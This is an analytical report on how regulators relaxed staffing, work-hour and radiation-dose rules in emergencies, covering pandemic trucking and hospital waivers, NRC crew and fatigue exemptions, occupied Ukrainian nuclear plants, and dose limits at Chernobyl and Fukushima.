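Pre-pandemic research suggests that such a reduction could be deadly. Linda Aiken and colleagues studied about 232,000 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1998 and 1999 and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days. If that relationship were causal and held during the pandemic, going from five patients per nurse to seven would raise the odds by about 14 percent. But hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways. Jack Needleman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing shifts within a single medical center. They reported in 2011 that a patient's risk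 of death rose by about 2 percent with each shift on which staffing was well below target.

Evidence on California's law itself is less favorable. Andrew Cook and colleagues found in 2012 that the ratios had increased staffing at hospitals that previously fell short, but that the patient outcomes they measured had not improved more there than at other hospitals. The law may therefore have saved fewer lives than Aiken's figures suggest.

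None of these studies covers the weeks of the waiver. Sameer Kadri and colleagues studied a period closer to it, using data on COVID-19 patients at 558 American hospitals from March to August 2020, but their study ended before California's waiver began. They estimated that nearly one in four of the deaths was potentially attributable to the strain of surging caseloads. That strain included shortages of beds and equipment as well as nurses, so the estimate does not isolate deaths caused by each nurse having more patients.

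### When the need had passed

Supporters of the waivers argued that they kept supplies moving and care available. This argument is most convincing for the first weeks of the pandemic, when stores were emptying, and for the worst weeks in hospitals. In March 2020, trucking companies could not have known how many deliveries would exceed the limits on drivers' hours, and it would have been hard to defend making a driver with a load of ventilators stop for 10 hours. But few carriers later reported using the waiver, which suggests that most of the country's freight was moving without it by late 2021.

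The objection that a waiver outlived its need is also strongest in trucking. A September notice in the Federal Register (2022) reported that carriers were mainly using the relief for groceries, paper products, livestock and animal feed. Use for COVID-19 tests, treatments and protective supplies had fallen by almost half since October 2021. In a filing that summer, FMCSA said the exemptions fundamentally conflicted with its safety mission, yet on August 31 it extended them by six weeks. It asked for public comments in September and let the waiver expire on October 15. Land Line's *COVID-19 emergency declaration ends* (2022) quotes the agency as saying that the reports and comments showed no remaining need for nationwide relief.

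Reporting requirements probably helped end the waiver, because the reports showed how little carriers used it. If the agency had required reports from the start, it might have ended the waiver a year earlier. A regulator that suspends a human-operation rule could require each site to report every shift it runs without the normal crew.

Medicare's waivers ended in stages. In June 2022, CMS withdrew its general waiver on nurse aides' training, saying that nursing home residents' care needed closer attention, but it let areas with training backlogs apply for more time. Most of the other waivers ended with the public health emergency on May 11, 2023, more than a year after the worst of the hospital crisis had passed.

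### What became permanent

Truck drivers got more flexible hours in September 2020, but under a rule proposed in 2019, before the pandemic, so it was not an emergency waiver made permanent. The rule lets drivers, for example, count time spent on duty but not driving toward their required 30-minute break, according to FMCSA. *Effects of HOS Regulations* (2023) found no significant change in crash or fatality rates afterward, but warned that the pandemic and the emergency waiver may have distorted the comparison.

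Experience with the waiver led FMCSA to restrict future ones. Under the old rules, a governor's emergency declaration automatically lifted nearly all federal truck safety rules for 30 days. FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) shortened this to 14 days and limited the exemption to the limits on drivers' hours. The agency admitted that it had no figures showing that the broader exemptions had made roads more dangerous. But it objected that governors had used them for purposes such as getting toys to stores before Christmas, and argued that a safety rule should stay in force unless someone shows a need to lift it.

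Several states and industry groups soon complained that the 14-day limit was too short. In January 2026, FMCSA proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to restore the 30-day period, though still only for hours limits. The agency noted that relief had lasted longer than 14 days after a Baltimore bridge collapsed and two hurricanes struck in 2024. It estimated that the change would save carriers and the government at most $2,600 a year in paperwork, but said that uncertainty over extensions could delay relief. An August FMCSA notice still gave the period as 14 days.

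In hospitals, the rules on physical presence changed most. From 2026, CMS permanently allowed doctors to supervise many outpatient services by live video. Congress has repeatedly extended the hospital-at-home program, most recently to 2030. These changes lasted because hospitals and many patients found them useful after the emergency, and hospitals had already built services around them. California's nurse ratios, by contrast, came back in full within about two months. Nurses had a strong union and a clear numerical rule to defend, and few people wanted to keep an arrangement that had overworked nurses.

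The government can also remove a staffing minimum without an emergency. In 2024, CMS adopted a rule requiring nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site at all times and provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. Nursing homes objected that they could not find or afford the staff. In 2025, federal courts struck down the main requirements, Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and CMS repealed them in December.

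### Emergencies of 2025 and 2026

Limits on truck drivers' hours are still among the rules American regulators suspend most readily. In December 2025, FMCSA lifted them for drivers carrying heating fuel in the Northeast after winter storms and a refinery power outage, and it had extended this relief three times by February, according to Overdrive's *HOS waivers for heating fuel haulers extended in 21 states* (2026). A separate declaration in January covered 40 states, but only for drivers directly helping to restore essential supplies or services. FleetOwner's *FMCSA issues 40-state winter weather HOS waiver to support emergency relief operations* (2026) notes that other safety rules stayed in effect. The agency sometimes refuses requests for relief, and says it denied the National Propane Gas Association's application for a winter-long exemption.

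Two later waivers responded to shortages and high prices instead of natural disasters. FMCSA's *Waiver For The Transportation Of Fertilizer Products In Select States* (2026) applied in 35 states from May 26 to August 26. It let drivers drive for up to 16 hours in every 24 if they took an unbroken rest of six hours in a sleeper berth or eight hours elsewhere. Carriers had to report crashes within five business days. The waiver also lifted the normal weekly limit of 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight, without replacing it. In principle, a driver could therefore drive 112 hours a week, although the separate ban on driving while fatigued still applied.

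FMCSA granted the fertilizer waiver under a law for unique events that are not emergencies. The law limits waivers to three months and requires the agency to find that safety will probably be no worse, but it does not require public notice or comment. The agency based its safety finding on the waiver's limited scope and conditions and offered no crash data. That finding is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2023 statement that long driving hours are a leading cause of fatigue.

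In September, with diesel at a record $6.29 a gallon during the war with Iran, the government issued a 90-day waiver for drivers carrying gasoline and diesel. Shepardson (2026), in *US temporarily eases curb on working hours for fuel truck drivers*, reports that it allows them to operate for 16 hours in a 24-hour period, up from 14. If the limit counts only driving time, as the fertilizer waiver's did, the normal limit is 11 hours and the increase is five hours rather than two. The rest requirements are unchanged, and the waiver is due to expire on December 16, according to KFBK News Radio's *Trump Administration Eases Truckers' Driving Hours Amid Fuel Crisis* (2026).

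Aviation regulators responded differently to a shortage of workers in late 2025. During a long government shutdown, air traffic controllers worked without pay and more of them stayed home. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports rather than have the remaining controllers handle normal traffic. The cut was 4 percent from November 7 and soon rose to 6 percent. The FAA lifted the order on November 17, after the shutdown had ended and staffing had recovered. It accepted fewer flights to preserve safety, but it had no machine that could have done the missing controllers' work.

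## Nuclear plants: hours exemptions, emergency deviations and minimum crews

Nuclear power stations faced a possible shortage of licensed workers in 2020. If enough operators fell ill, a plant could have the others work longer hours, run with a smaller crew or stop generating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relaxed its limits on work hours but offered no relief from minimum crew requirements. It warned that it would require plants to shut down "if they cannot appropriately staff their facilities", according to EUCI's *NRC to grant waivers for work hour limits at nuclear units*.

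### Hours, crews and departures from the license

The hours limits in section 26.205 of the NRC's regulations date from 2008. The NRC adopted them after a petition from Barry Quigley, a nuclear worker, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*. Even in ordinary times, a plant can waive a limit for one person if a shift manager decides the work is necessary to prevent or deal with a threat to safety or security, and a supervisor finds the person fit to continue. Plant owners must report their waivers to the NRC every year.

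The minimum-crew rule, section 50.54(m), is much less flexible. A single-reactor site needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is running. According to NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024), before the Three Mile Island accident a senior operator only had to be at the plant or on call, with one licensed person at the controls. Shutting down the reactor reduces the requirement to one senior operator and one operator, who are still needed because the fuel continues to produce heat.

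The rule makes a small allowance for emergencies such as a sudden illness. A plant's technical specifications, which are part of its license, typically let a shift fall below the minimum for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided the plant acts immediately to restore the full crew.

Sections 50.54(x) and (y) cover emergencies in which following the license would be dangerous. A plant may depart from its license if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and if no action the license permits would obviously protect people equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The plant does not have to wait for the NRC's permission, but it must notify the agency within an hour.

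The minimum crew is a condition of every large reactor's license, so a senior operator could arguably use this power to keep a reactor running short-handed for a while. But the operator would have to be acting to protect the public immediately, and avoiding a loss of revenue would not qualify. An automatic controller could not invoke the power by itself, because a licensed person has to give the approval.

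The NRC can use enforcement discretion in some situations the emergency power does not cover. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that a reactor is safest either shut down or operating at power, and that moving between the two can increase risk. The NRC may therefore have a safety reason, as well as an economic one, to let a plant keep running while it briefly breaks a rule.

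### The 2020 exemption

On March 28, 2020, the NRC announced that it would offer exemptions from the hours limits. NRC staff explained in *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption* that the 2008 rulemaking had not considered a sudden and possibly long loss of workers. They conceded that shutting down every reactor until the pandemic passed would generally reduce the demand for staff, but argued that the country's need for electricity justified considering requests to keep plants running.

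To get an exemption, a plant had to state that the pandemic was affecting its staffing and that it could no longer meet the work-hour limits. It did not need a confirmed infection on site, because measures to prevent infection could be reason enough. The exemption could cover any group of workers subject to the limits, including groups that were not short-staffed. The plant also had to describe its fatigue controls, for which staff guidance from the NRC (2020) set the minimum.

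| | Ordinary limit | Limit under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Hours in any 48 | 26 | No separate limit |
| Hours in any seven days | 72 | 86 |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours, with some exceptions | 10 hours |
| Longer rest | 34 hours in every nine days | No more than 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts |
| Days off on 12-hour shifts | An average of two to three a week, depending on the job | At least six in any 30 days |

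Other safeguards against fatigue stayed in force. Plants still had to watch workers for signs of impairment, let them declare themselves too tired to work, and assess anyone who might be too tired. Each exemption lasted 60 days. A plant that wanted more time had to apply again, and the NRC would consider the hours its staff had already worked. NIRS (2020), an antinuclear group, wanted an emergency rule that treated the pandemic itself as a fitness-for-duty matter affecting the safe operation of reactors.

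The NRC aimed to decide on each request within three days. A project manager, expected to spend about 10 hours on it, compared the request with a checklist and used a model approval letter that the agency's technical reviewers had already accepted. The manager could not demand stricter controls than the standard ones. The review therefore mainly confirmed that the plant had made the required commitments, and the NRC relied on inspectors to find out whether the plant kept them.

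### How many operators a plant needs

The exemption's most noticeable change was to raise the weekly limit from 72 hours to 86. Workers on 12-hour shifts could now work seven days a week (84 hours) instead of six (72 hours).

The table shows how many people it takes to fill one post for all 168 hours of the week under different work-hour limits, and how many licensed operators a plant with one running reactor would need for its four posts. It leaves out training, leave and sickness.

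| Limit | Average hours per person per week | People per post | Operators for four posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 54-hour average | 54 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 72 hours every week | 72 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 86 hours every week | 86 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Six days off in 30, on 12-hour shifts | 67 | 2.5 | 10 |

Over a month, the requirement for days off limits working hours more than the weekly maximum does. Six days off in 30 leaves 24 working days, or 288 hours on 12-hour shifts. A post staffed around the clock takes 720 hours to fill over those 30 days, so it needs 2.5 people. Working 14 hours a day would reduce this to 2.1, but 14-hour shifts do not divide evenly into a 24-hour day.

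The exemption therefore did not let people work 86 hours week after week. Its larger effect was to relax the ordinary requirement for days off, which holds operators on 12-hour shifts to an average of about 54 hours a week. The new terms resembled those already used during refueling, when operators may work for up to 60 days with only three days off in every 15. An average of 67 hours a week is still above the roughly 60 at which British munitions workers' output leveled off, although monitoring a control panel is very different from making munitions.

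Under NRC guidance, a large reactor should have enough licensed staff to fill five rotating shifts, which would be 20 people for four posts. Based on the table, such a plant could lose seven people and still meet the 54-hour average. With the exemption, it could lose 10. If it lost many more, it would soon be unable to provide a minimum crew, no matter how much overtime the remaining operators were willing to work.

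### Use of the exemption and evidence on fatigue

By April 23, 2020, seven plants had received work-hour exemptions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020). Power Magazine reported that the NRC had answered all seven requests within three days. The plants had asked for similar relief for operators, maintenance workers, fire brigades and security guards.

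Plants were still applying for exemptions the following year. In February 2021, the NRC exempted Calvert Cliffs, Comanche Peak, LaSalle and Nine Mile Point, according to its *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021). Comanche Peak and LaSalle had labeled their requests "subsequent", which suggests they were renewing earlier relief. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) adds Fermi, Clinton and Limerick in April. Limerick had been among the first seven plants a year earlier.

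These reports name at least eight plants with hours exemptions, but the true number is probably higher. NRC's *NRR Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Public Health Emergency Response* (2021) counts about 200 pandemic exemptions for reactors but does not separate hours exemptions from others, such as those for training. The number of exemptions also does not show how many people worked the extra hours, because a plant could get an exemption as a precaution.

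There is little evidence on whether the longer hours made operators dangerously tired. No serious reactor accident followed, but such accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence about the risk. The NRC reviewed its oversight during the pandemic in its *Initial Report on Challenges, Lessons Learned and Best Practices* (2021) and *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned* (2022). Both dealt mainly with how inspectors had done their work, and neither includes worker fatigue among its main conclusions. The later review supported continuing to look for declines in plants' performance that the pandemic response might have caused.

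Inspectors also had fewer chances to notice tired workers. The NRC normally has inspectors at each plant every working day, but early in the pandemic it told them to visit about once every three business days. They could check staffing and overtime records remotely, but those records do not show whether an operator is struggling to stay awake.

The exemption removed another source of information, because plants no longer had to complete individual waivers for the workers it covered. A plant's waiver count could therefore fall just as its staff began working longer hours.

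### Running below the minimum crew

The NRC offered faster decisions in seven areas, which it listed in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission management of the Covid-19 situation* (2021), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency. They covered working hours, equipment reports, operators' retraining and medical exams, security training, respirator checks, fire brigade training, and emergency exercises, but not the minimum crew.

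The NRC's published accounts of its pandemic relief do not mention any exemption from the crew rule. A plant may still have asked for one, because the public notices list the exemptions the agency granted, and a plant could withdraw a request that was likely to fail. A 2008 template in the NRC's document collection had already addressed staffing below the minimum during a pandemic.

Some of the other exemptions helped plants keep full crews. Without them, an operator whose medical exam or retraining was overdue might have had to stop working, even if healthy and competent. The NRC says it stopped considering these exemptions for operators when the public health emergency ended in May 2023.

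In the United States, the NRC was willing to relax limits on working hours first, and said it would give up a plant's electricity before accepting inadequate staffing. But no American plant appears to have become so short of operators that the agency had to do so. If many plants had run short at once during a heat wave, the NRC would have had to choose between enforcing the crew rule and avoiding a possible blackout.

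Shutting down a plant is also an option only while other generators can replace its output. A rule requiring human operation of a regional grid control room could not rely on shutdown, because stopping the control room's work would endanger the electricity supply it protects.

### New reactors and the 2026 proposals

Permanent rule changes may reduce reactor crews more than the pandemic did. The minimum operator numbers adopted in 1983 reflect how people operate large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC's 2024 draft guidance acknowledges that these minimums could be too high or too low for other designs.

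Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, lets applicants propose their own minimum crews. The NRC reviews whether the proposed crew could keep the plant safe in all modes of operation. Under the draft guidance, applicants whose operators must act to control an accident have to explain how many reactors each control room and each operator would handle. They can propose running reactors at several sites from one control room. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that the final rules also allow for the possibility of reduced staffing and remote operation.

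Staffing remains mandatory under the change. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant must maintain the crew in its approved plan until it has permanently shut down and removed the fuel from the reactor. But running several reactors from one control room would mean that a disruption there could affect all of them, and the room would have fewer people for each reactor.

Part 53 also lets automation replace human monitoring during load following, in which a reactor changes its output to match demand for electricity. A licensed person must normally monitor the plant while anyone operates equipment, other than the controls, that could affect the reactor's power. This requirement does not apply during load following if an operator, an automated control system or a suitably conservative automatic protection system can immediately reject an unsafe demand.

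Part 53 still requires a person to approve any emergency departure from the license before it happens. At plants designed to get through an accident without operator help, a "generally licensed" operator can give this approval. These operators qualify through the plant's approved program rather than through an individual NRC license.

In May 2026, the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). Some plants under Part 57 could design their own programs for keeping workers fit for duty. One way to qualify, Pillsbury (2026) explains, would be to show that an accident would expose people to no more than 1 rem of radiation even if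 no operator acted.

This is a reasonable basis for requiring fewer people if a crew's only purpose is to prevent a radiation accident, but it does not address the risk of depending on an AI system that people can no longer replace. A reactor that is very unlikely to release radiation could still be a chokepoint for a town or military base with no other power supply.

For existing plants, the NRC proposed in June to make relief like that of 2020 available without a new exemption each time. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would relax the hours limits during a "sequestration event", when outside conditions force workers to stay at the plant. The plant could use substitute fatigue controls for up to 60 days. The same proposal would end the annual reports on fatigue management, making it harder for the NRC to see how plants used the relief.

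These proposals are part of a general overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025. In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target to have the new rules ready by November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

### Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia under occupation

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site in Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion. The plant's last reactor had closed in 2000, but staff still had to look after radioactive waste and more than 20,000 spent fuel assemblies. About 210 technical workers and guards were on duty, and their replacements could not reach them.

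On March 9, the site lost outside power, and the staff relied on diesel generators for several days. On March 13, the International Atomic Energy Agency relayed a report from Ukraine's nuclear regulator that workers had stopped repairing and maintaining safety equipment, partly because they were physically and psychologically exhausted. About half of the technical staff went home on March 20, after nearly 600 hours at the site, and most of the others left the next day. Ukrainian colleagues replaced them.

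The site had workers throughout, but the same people could not keep doing all the work for nearly four weeks. A minimum crew depends on a supply of rested replacements, so a government cannot lift limits on working hours for long without weakening the protection the crew provides.

Russian forces captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, on March 4. Ukrainian operators stayed in the control rooms, but two days later the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the plant's managers needed the Russian commander's approval for any action, including technical operation of the reactors. The American rule on emergencies is almost the reverse, requiring a licensed operator to approve a departure from normal procedure.

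Before the war, the plant employed about 11,500 people. Many left after the occupation, and Russia pressed those who stayed to sign contracts with a new Russian operating company. On February 1, 2024, that company barred workers still employed by Energoatom, the Ukrainian owner. That month, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the Russian company had about 4,500 staff at the plant and was considering 940 job applications.

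The plant needed fewer people than before the war because its last reactor had stopped generating electricity in September 2022 and all six were in cold shutdown by April 2024. The fall in staff numbers therefore does not by itself prove that the control rooms lacked a minimum crew. Restarting the reactors would require more operators who knew the equipment, as well as reliable power and cooling water.

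At first, the occupiers had little choice but to use the Ukrainian staff, because they could not quickly replace so many people who knew the plant. This gave the workers some leverage, although the soldiers limited it. Once the Russian company had recruited enough people to run the plant without the workers who refused its contracts, it barred those workers from the plant. An occupier with software that could run the plant might have barred them much sooner.

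## Radiation dose limits at Chernobyl and Fukushima

The crews at Ukraine's occupied nuclear sites worked under armed guard, but the reactors did not release large amounts of radiation. After the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, radiation determined how long anyone could work. The Soviet and Japanese governments let workers receive higher doses than the normal rules allowed.

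### How a dose limit works

The sievert measures the likely harm that radiation does to a person, allowing for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. A chest X-ray delivers about 0.1 mSv, according to CBS News.

Japan limits radiation workers to 50 mSv in a year and 100 mSv in five years, compared with 1 mSv a year for the public, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013). In 2011, Japan had a separate limit of 100 mSv for emergency work after an accident, so a worker could lawfully receive the full five-year limit in a few days.

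Large doses can make people ill within days or weeks. Keeping below 500 mSv should prevent this, according to *Sievert or Gray*, a review of emergency standards. Smaller doses mainly raise the risk of cancer years later. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Station*, an article for health professionals, estimates that 250 mSv adds one to two percentage points to a natural lifetime risk of about 40 percent. An emergency limit of 250 mSv therefore protects workers from immediate illness but leaves them with some added risk of cancer.

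Raising the limit lets each worker stay longer:

allowed time = dose limit ÷ dose rate

At 400 mSv an hour, a level measured at Fukushima on March 15, 2011, a worker would reach a 100 mSv limit in 15 minutes and a 250 mSv limit in 37.5 minutes.

Useful working time can increase by more than these figures suggest. If getting in and out takes five minutes at the same dose rate, each person's working time rises from 10 minutes to 32.5. A task that needs five hours of work would then take 10 people instead of 30. The higher limit reduces the total dose because fewer people have to walk in and out, but each of them bears more of the risk. This trade-off is most attractive when few people know how to do the job.

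### Chernobyl, 1986–1990

About 400 people were at the Chernobyl plant on the night of the explosion, and the radiation overwhelmed all their dosimeters. Doctors later estimated that 21 of them received between 6,000 and 16,000 mSv, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*.

Dose limits mattered more in the recovery work that followed. The Soviet government set a general limit of 250 mSv for the first year. Soldiers worked under the army's wartime limit of 500 mSv until the defense ministry reduced it to 250 mSv that May. The government later lowered the general limit twice as conditions improved.

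| Year | General annual limit (mSv) | Average recorded dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 250 | 170 |
| 1987 | 100 | 130 |
| 1988 | 50 | 30 |
| 1989 | 50 | 15 |

The average recorded dose in 1987 was higher than that year's general limit. Officials could authorize up to 250 mSv for especially important work, which may explain part of the difference.

As many as 600,000 people took part in the Chernobyl recovery, including about 240,000 from the armed forces. About 226,000 worked within 30 kilometers of the reactor in 1986 and 1987, when doses were highest. The national registries record doses for only 52 percent of workers from 1986 to 1989, and for 45 percent of those from the first year. Until mid-June 1986, supervisors estimated doses from radiation readings in the area. When they assigned one estimate to a whole group, it could be wrong by a factor of three to five. Blood tests on a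 limited number of workers gave results compatible with the records, so the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found no sign that the records systematically overstated doses. The tests do not establish how many workers exceeded the limit.

In the autumn of 1986, the authorities at Chernobyl needed to clear reactor fuel and graphite from the roofs beside the destroyed reactor before they could finish enclosing it. They first tried remote-controlled machines. Some removed debris for a while, but others got stuck in rubble or broke down in the radiation. Commanders then sent up more than 3,000 soldiers, many of them reservists wearing improvised lead armor. At 10,000 mSv an hour, a person reaches a limit of 250 mSv in 90 seconds. A soldier typically threw a shovelful or two over the edge and left within a few minutes, often much sooner.

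The army could do this because it had thousands of men it could order onto the roof and the task required little skill. A high limit would have achieved much less if each trip had required an experienced reactor operator.

### Raising the limit at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three days later, the Prime Minister's Office demanded a higher emergency dose limit, according to *Temporary Increase in the Emergency Exposure Dose Limit* (Yasui, 2014). Yasui, an official at the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, writes that the ministry saw no alternative to raising the limit but chose the new limit, 250 mSv, itself.

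The ministry considered the effects of 500 mSv, which could temporarily reduce white blood cells and weaken resistance to infection. It regarded 250 mSv as the lowest dose that damaged chromosomes in those cells, though without clear symptoms. Politics may also have ruled out a 500 mSv limit. The blog post *#Fukushima I Nuke Plant* (2011) translates a lawmaker's message quoting an official who thought that going from 100 to 500 would be too drastic. This evidence is secondhand but consistent with Yasui's account.

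According to Kumai's *Nuclear watchdog proposes raising maximum radiation dose to 250 millisieverts*, members of the government's Radiation Council approved the change by email because they feared the old limit would leave too few workers. The ministry published the ordinance on March 15 and backdated it by a day. It applied only to the damaged plant. Some contractors said they would keep their own employees to the old limit.

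On April 1, the government's nuclear safety agency also proposed loosening the normal limits by not counting emergency doses toward them. It predicted that otherwise about 1,600 workers would exceed 50 mSv and 320 would exceed 100 mSv, leaving other nuclear plants short of qualified staff. Kyodo News' *Japan to scrap workers’ annual radiation dose limit at normal times* (2011) reported that only 70,000 people in the country could do such work.

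The health ministry refused, because a dose does the same harm whether or not there is an emergency. On April 28, the ministry compromised by letting former emergency workers exceed the annual limit if they stayed within 100 mSv over five years. The predicted shortage never occurred, partly because far fewer workers than expected received such high doses.

### Who received the highest doses

A TEPCO manager's article in Nuclear Engineering International gives the doses of 21,622 people who worked at the plant between March 2011 and April 2012.

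| Dose (mSv) | TEPCO employees | Other workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 250 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 100–250 | 140 | 21 | 161 |
| 50–100 | 452 | 326 | 778 |
| 10–50 | 1,106 | 5,373 | 6,479 |
| Under 10 | 1,715 | 12,483 | 14,198 |
| **Total** | **3,419** | **18,203** | **21,622** |

The average dose was about 12 mSv and the maximum was 678.8 mSv. The old emergency limit of 100 mSv was exceeded by 167 people, fewer than one in 100, and 146 of them worked for TEPCO. A later count raised the number to 174. Most of the workforce could therefore have done its work under the old limit, and the higher one mattered mainly for a small group that knew the plant.

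Three of the six people who exceeded 250 mSv were operators in the control room for Units 3 and 4, and the others were maintenance workers at Units 1 and 2. They received most of their dose from radioactive material that had entered their bodies. TEPCO's report on the causes, *福島第一原子力発電所における緊急時作業に従事した放射線業務従事者の線量限度を超える被ばくに係る原因究明及び再発防止対策の策定について* (2011), attributes 590 mSv of the most exposed worker's dose to internal exposure and 88 mSv to external exposure. Timing a worker's stay cannot control this kind of internal dose, because inhaled material keeps irradiating the body after the worker leaves.

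The control room had lost its ventilation, and the operators were on duty so long that they had to eat and drink there. Their masks also leaked. Better masks and a protected air supply might have kept all six workers below 250 mSv without taking anyone off the job.

Other safeguards also failed. The tsunami left only about 320 usable dosimeters, so for the second half of March, TEPCO gave one to each outdoor work group and recorded its reading for every member. Yasui (2018) reports in *Lessons learned from radiation protection for emergency response and remediation/decontamination work* that until May, new workers received only 30 minutes of training. Names in the handwritten dosimeter logs were sometimes incomplete or illegible, and TEPCO never identified some of the people listed. In 2013, the ministry had the doses of 479 workers corrected.

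A limit also gives workers and employers a reason to conceal doses, because anyone who reaches it has to stop work. In December 2011, officials learned that a subcontractor had told its workers to cover their dosimeters with lead plates.

### Withdrawing the higher limit

In August 2011, the health minister proposed a phased return to the old limit. From November 1, the 100 mSv limit applied again to new workers, unless they were dealing with trouble in systems such as reactor cooling. The ministry abolished the exemption on December 16, when the government declared the reactors stable.

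TEPCO was reluctant to lose experienced employees who had passed 100 mSv. The ministry offered to keep the higher limit for shift supervisors for a few months while they passed on their knowledge, but Yasui reports that TEPCO considered this too short to train replacements. The ministry eventually allowed about 50 specialists to continue under the 250 mSv limit until April 30, 2012.

Ministers withdrew the exemption once the work no longer required it. Otherwise it could have lasted much longer, because it was set to expire when the declared nuclear emergency ended, and that declaration was still in force more than a decade after the accident.

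### From exception to permanent rule

Japan later restored the higher limit as a standing emergency power. In December 2014, the country's new nuclear regulator suggested raising the limit for future accidents (Fukumiya, *Health ministry proposes more than doubling radiation exposure limit*, 2015). The amended rules took effect on April 1, 2016 (Ministry of the Environment, *Dose Limits*, 2013, later updated). They let the health minister apply a limit of up to 250 mSv during a nuclear emergency.

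An expert panel had set out the conditions for the higher limit in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Expert Meeting on the Long-term Healthcare etc. of Workers* (2015). The limit would cover only people named in advance in the operator's emergency plan, mainly its own employees. These workers would agree to the work in their employment contracts and receive special training, with practical refreshers every year. The panel said the minister should withdraw the higher limit as early as possible, even if the declared emergency continued.

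The panel also recommended keeping each emergency worker's lifetime dose below 1,000 mSv. It spread the remaining allowance evenly over the years until the worker turned 68:

five-year limit = 5 × (1,000 − dose so far) ÷ (68 − age)

A 45-year-old who had already received 600 mSv could receive about 87 mSv over the next five years, which the panel would round down to 85. A 23-year-old with the same dose could receive only 40 mSv. If the formula gave more than 100 mSv, the ordinary five-year limit would apply.

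### The argument over 250 mSv

Japanese regulators argue that 250 mSv was enough to manage an accident with several meltdowns and stayed below the level that clearly causes acute illness. The panel acknowledged that few data existed on blood damage between 250 and about 500 mSv, and regarded 250 mSv as the cautious choice. Yasui argued for settling the procedure before the next accident so that politicians would not have to improvise it.

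Foreign standards give regulators some support. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) advises generally keeping on-site emergency workers below 100 mSv, but accepts a few hundred in exceptional circumstances, to save lives or stop an accident from worsening. American guidance in RadResponder's *Worker Safety* uses 250 mSv for saving lives or protecting large populations. However, the International Atomic Energy Agency allowed only 100 mSv for vital repairs and reserved 500 mSv for lifesaving, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan to raise worker emergency radiation exposure limits*. These differences support the conclusion of *Re-establishment of post-accident procedures for setting emergency dose limits* (2019) that science alone cannot set the limit and society must also agree on it.

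Critics say Japan made the higher limit permanent without justifying it. In *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, written for the accident's fifteenth anniversary, Iida (2026) of the Tokyo Occupational Safety and Health Center argues that the government never gave a solid explanation for the 2011 increase or verified that it was valid. He also cites a study of about 300,000 nuclear workers in Britain, France and the United States as evidence that doses below 100 mSv can cause fatal cancer. Japan has recognized 17 illnesses among Fukushima workers as work-related, including eight leukemias, but it does not accept that doses under 100 mSv cause solid tumors.

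The ministry published its medical reasoning, so the claim that the government gave no solid explanation goes too far. But that reasoning mainly concerned immediate illness, whereas Iida's strongest evidence concerns cancer. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, the estimate of one to two percentage points per 250 mSv implies roughly 10 to 20 additional cancers among the 21,622 workers, compared with more than 8,000 that would occur anyway. Workers who exceeded 100 mSv received only about a tenth of the group's combined dose, so most of the additional cancers would come from doses that the old emergency limit also allowed. Compensation for lower doses is therefore at least as important as the choice between limits of 100 and 250 mSv.

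Workers' consent to the higher limit may also not be fully voluntary. Kumai quotes a veteran plant worker who suspected that subcontractors' employees would agree to it, and who saw the promised cancer checks as a way to ease workers' anxiety. Applying the higher limit only to designated staff reduces this problem, but an employee whose career depends on the plant may still find it hard to refuse.

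### Whether robots could replace these workers

Robots entered Fukushima's damaged reactor buildings in April 2011 to measure radiation and send back pictures, but people still had to restore instruments, connect power supplies and operate equipment. Niigata Prefecture's *高線量下の作業に関する提言について*, a set of recommendations on work at high doses, concluded that allowing people to exceed 100 mSv had been effective. It also noted that some places were too hot or radioactive for anyone to enter. It asked plant operators to identify such places in advance and equip them for remote operation.

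TEPCO has since used machines in places where no person could survive for long. In November 2024, it retrieved a sample of melted fuel from Unit 2 with a remotely operated telescopic device. The sample weighed less than a gram, and three reactors hold an estimated 880 tons of debris. Workers had delayed the retrieval by assembling the device's pipes in the wrong order, and its cameras later failed, probably because of radiation.

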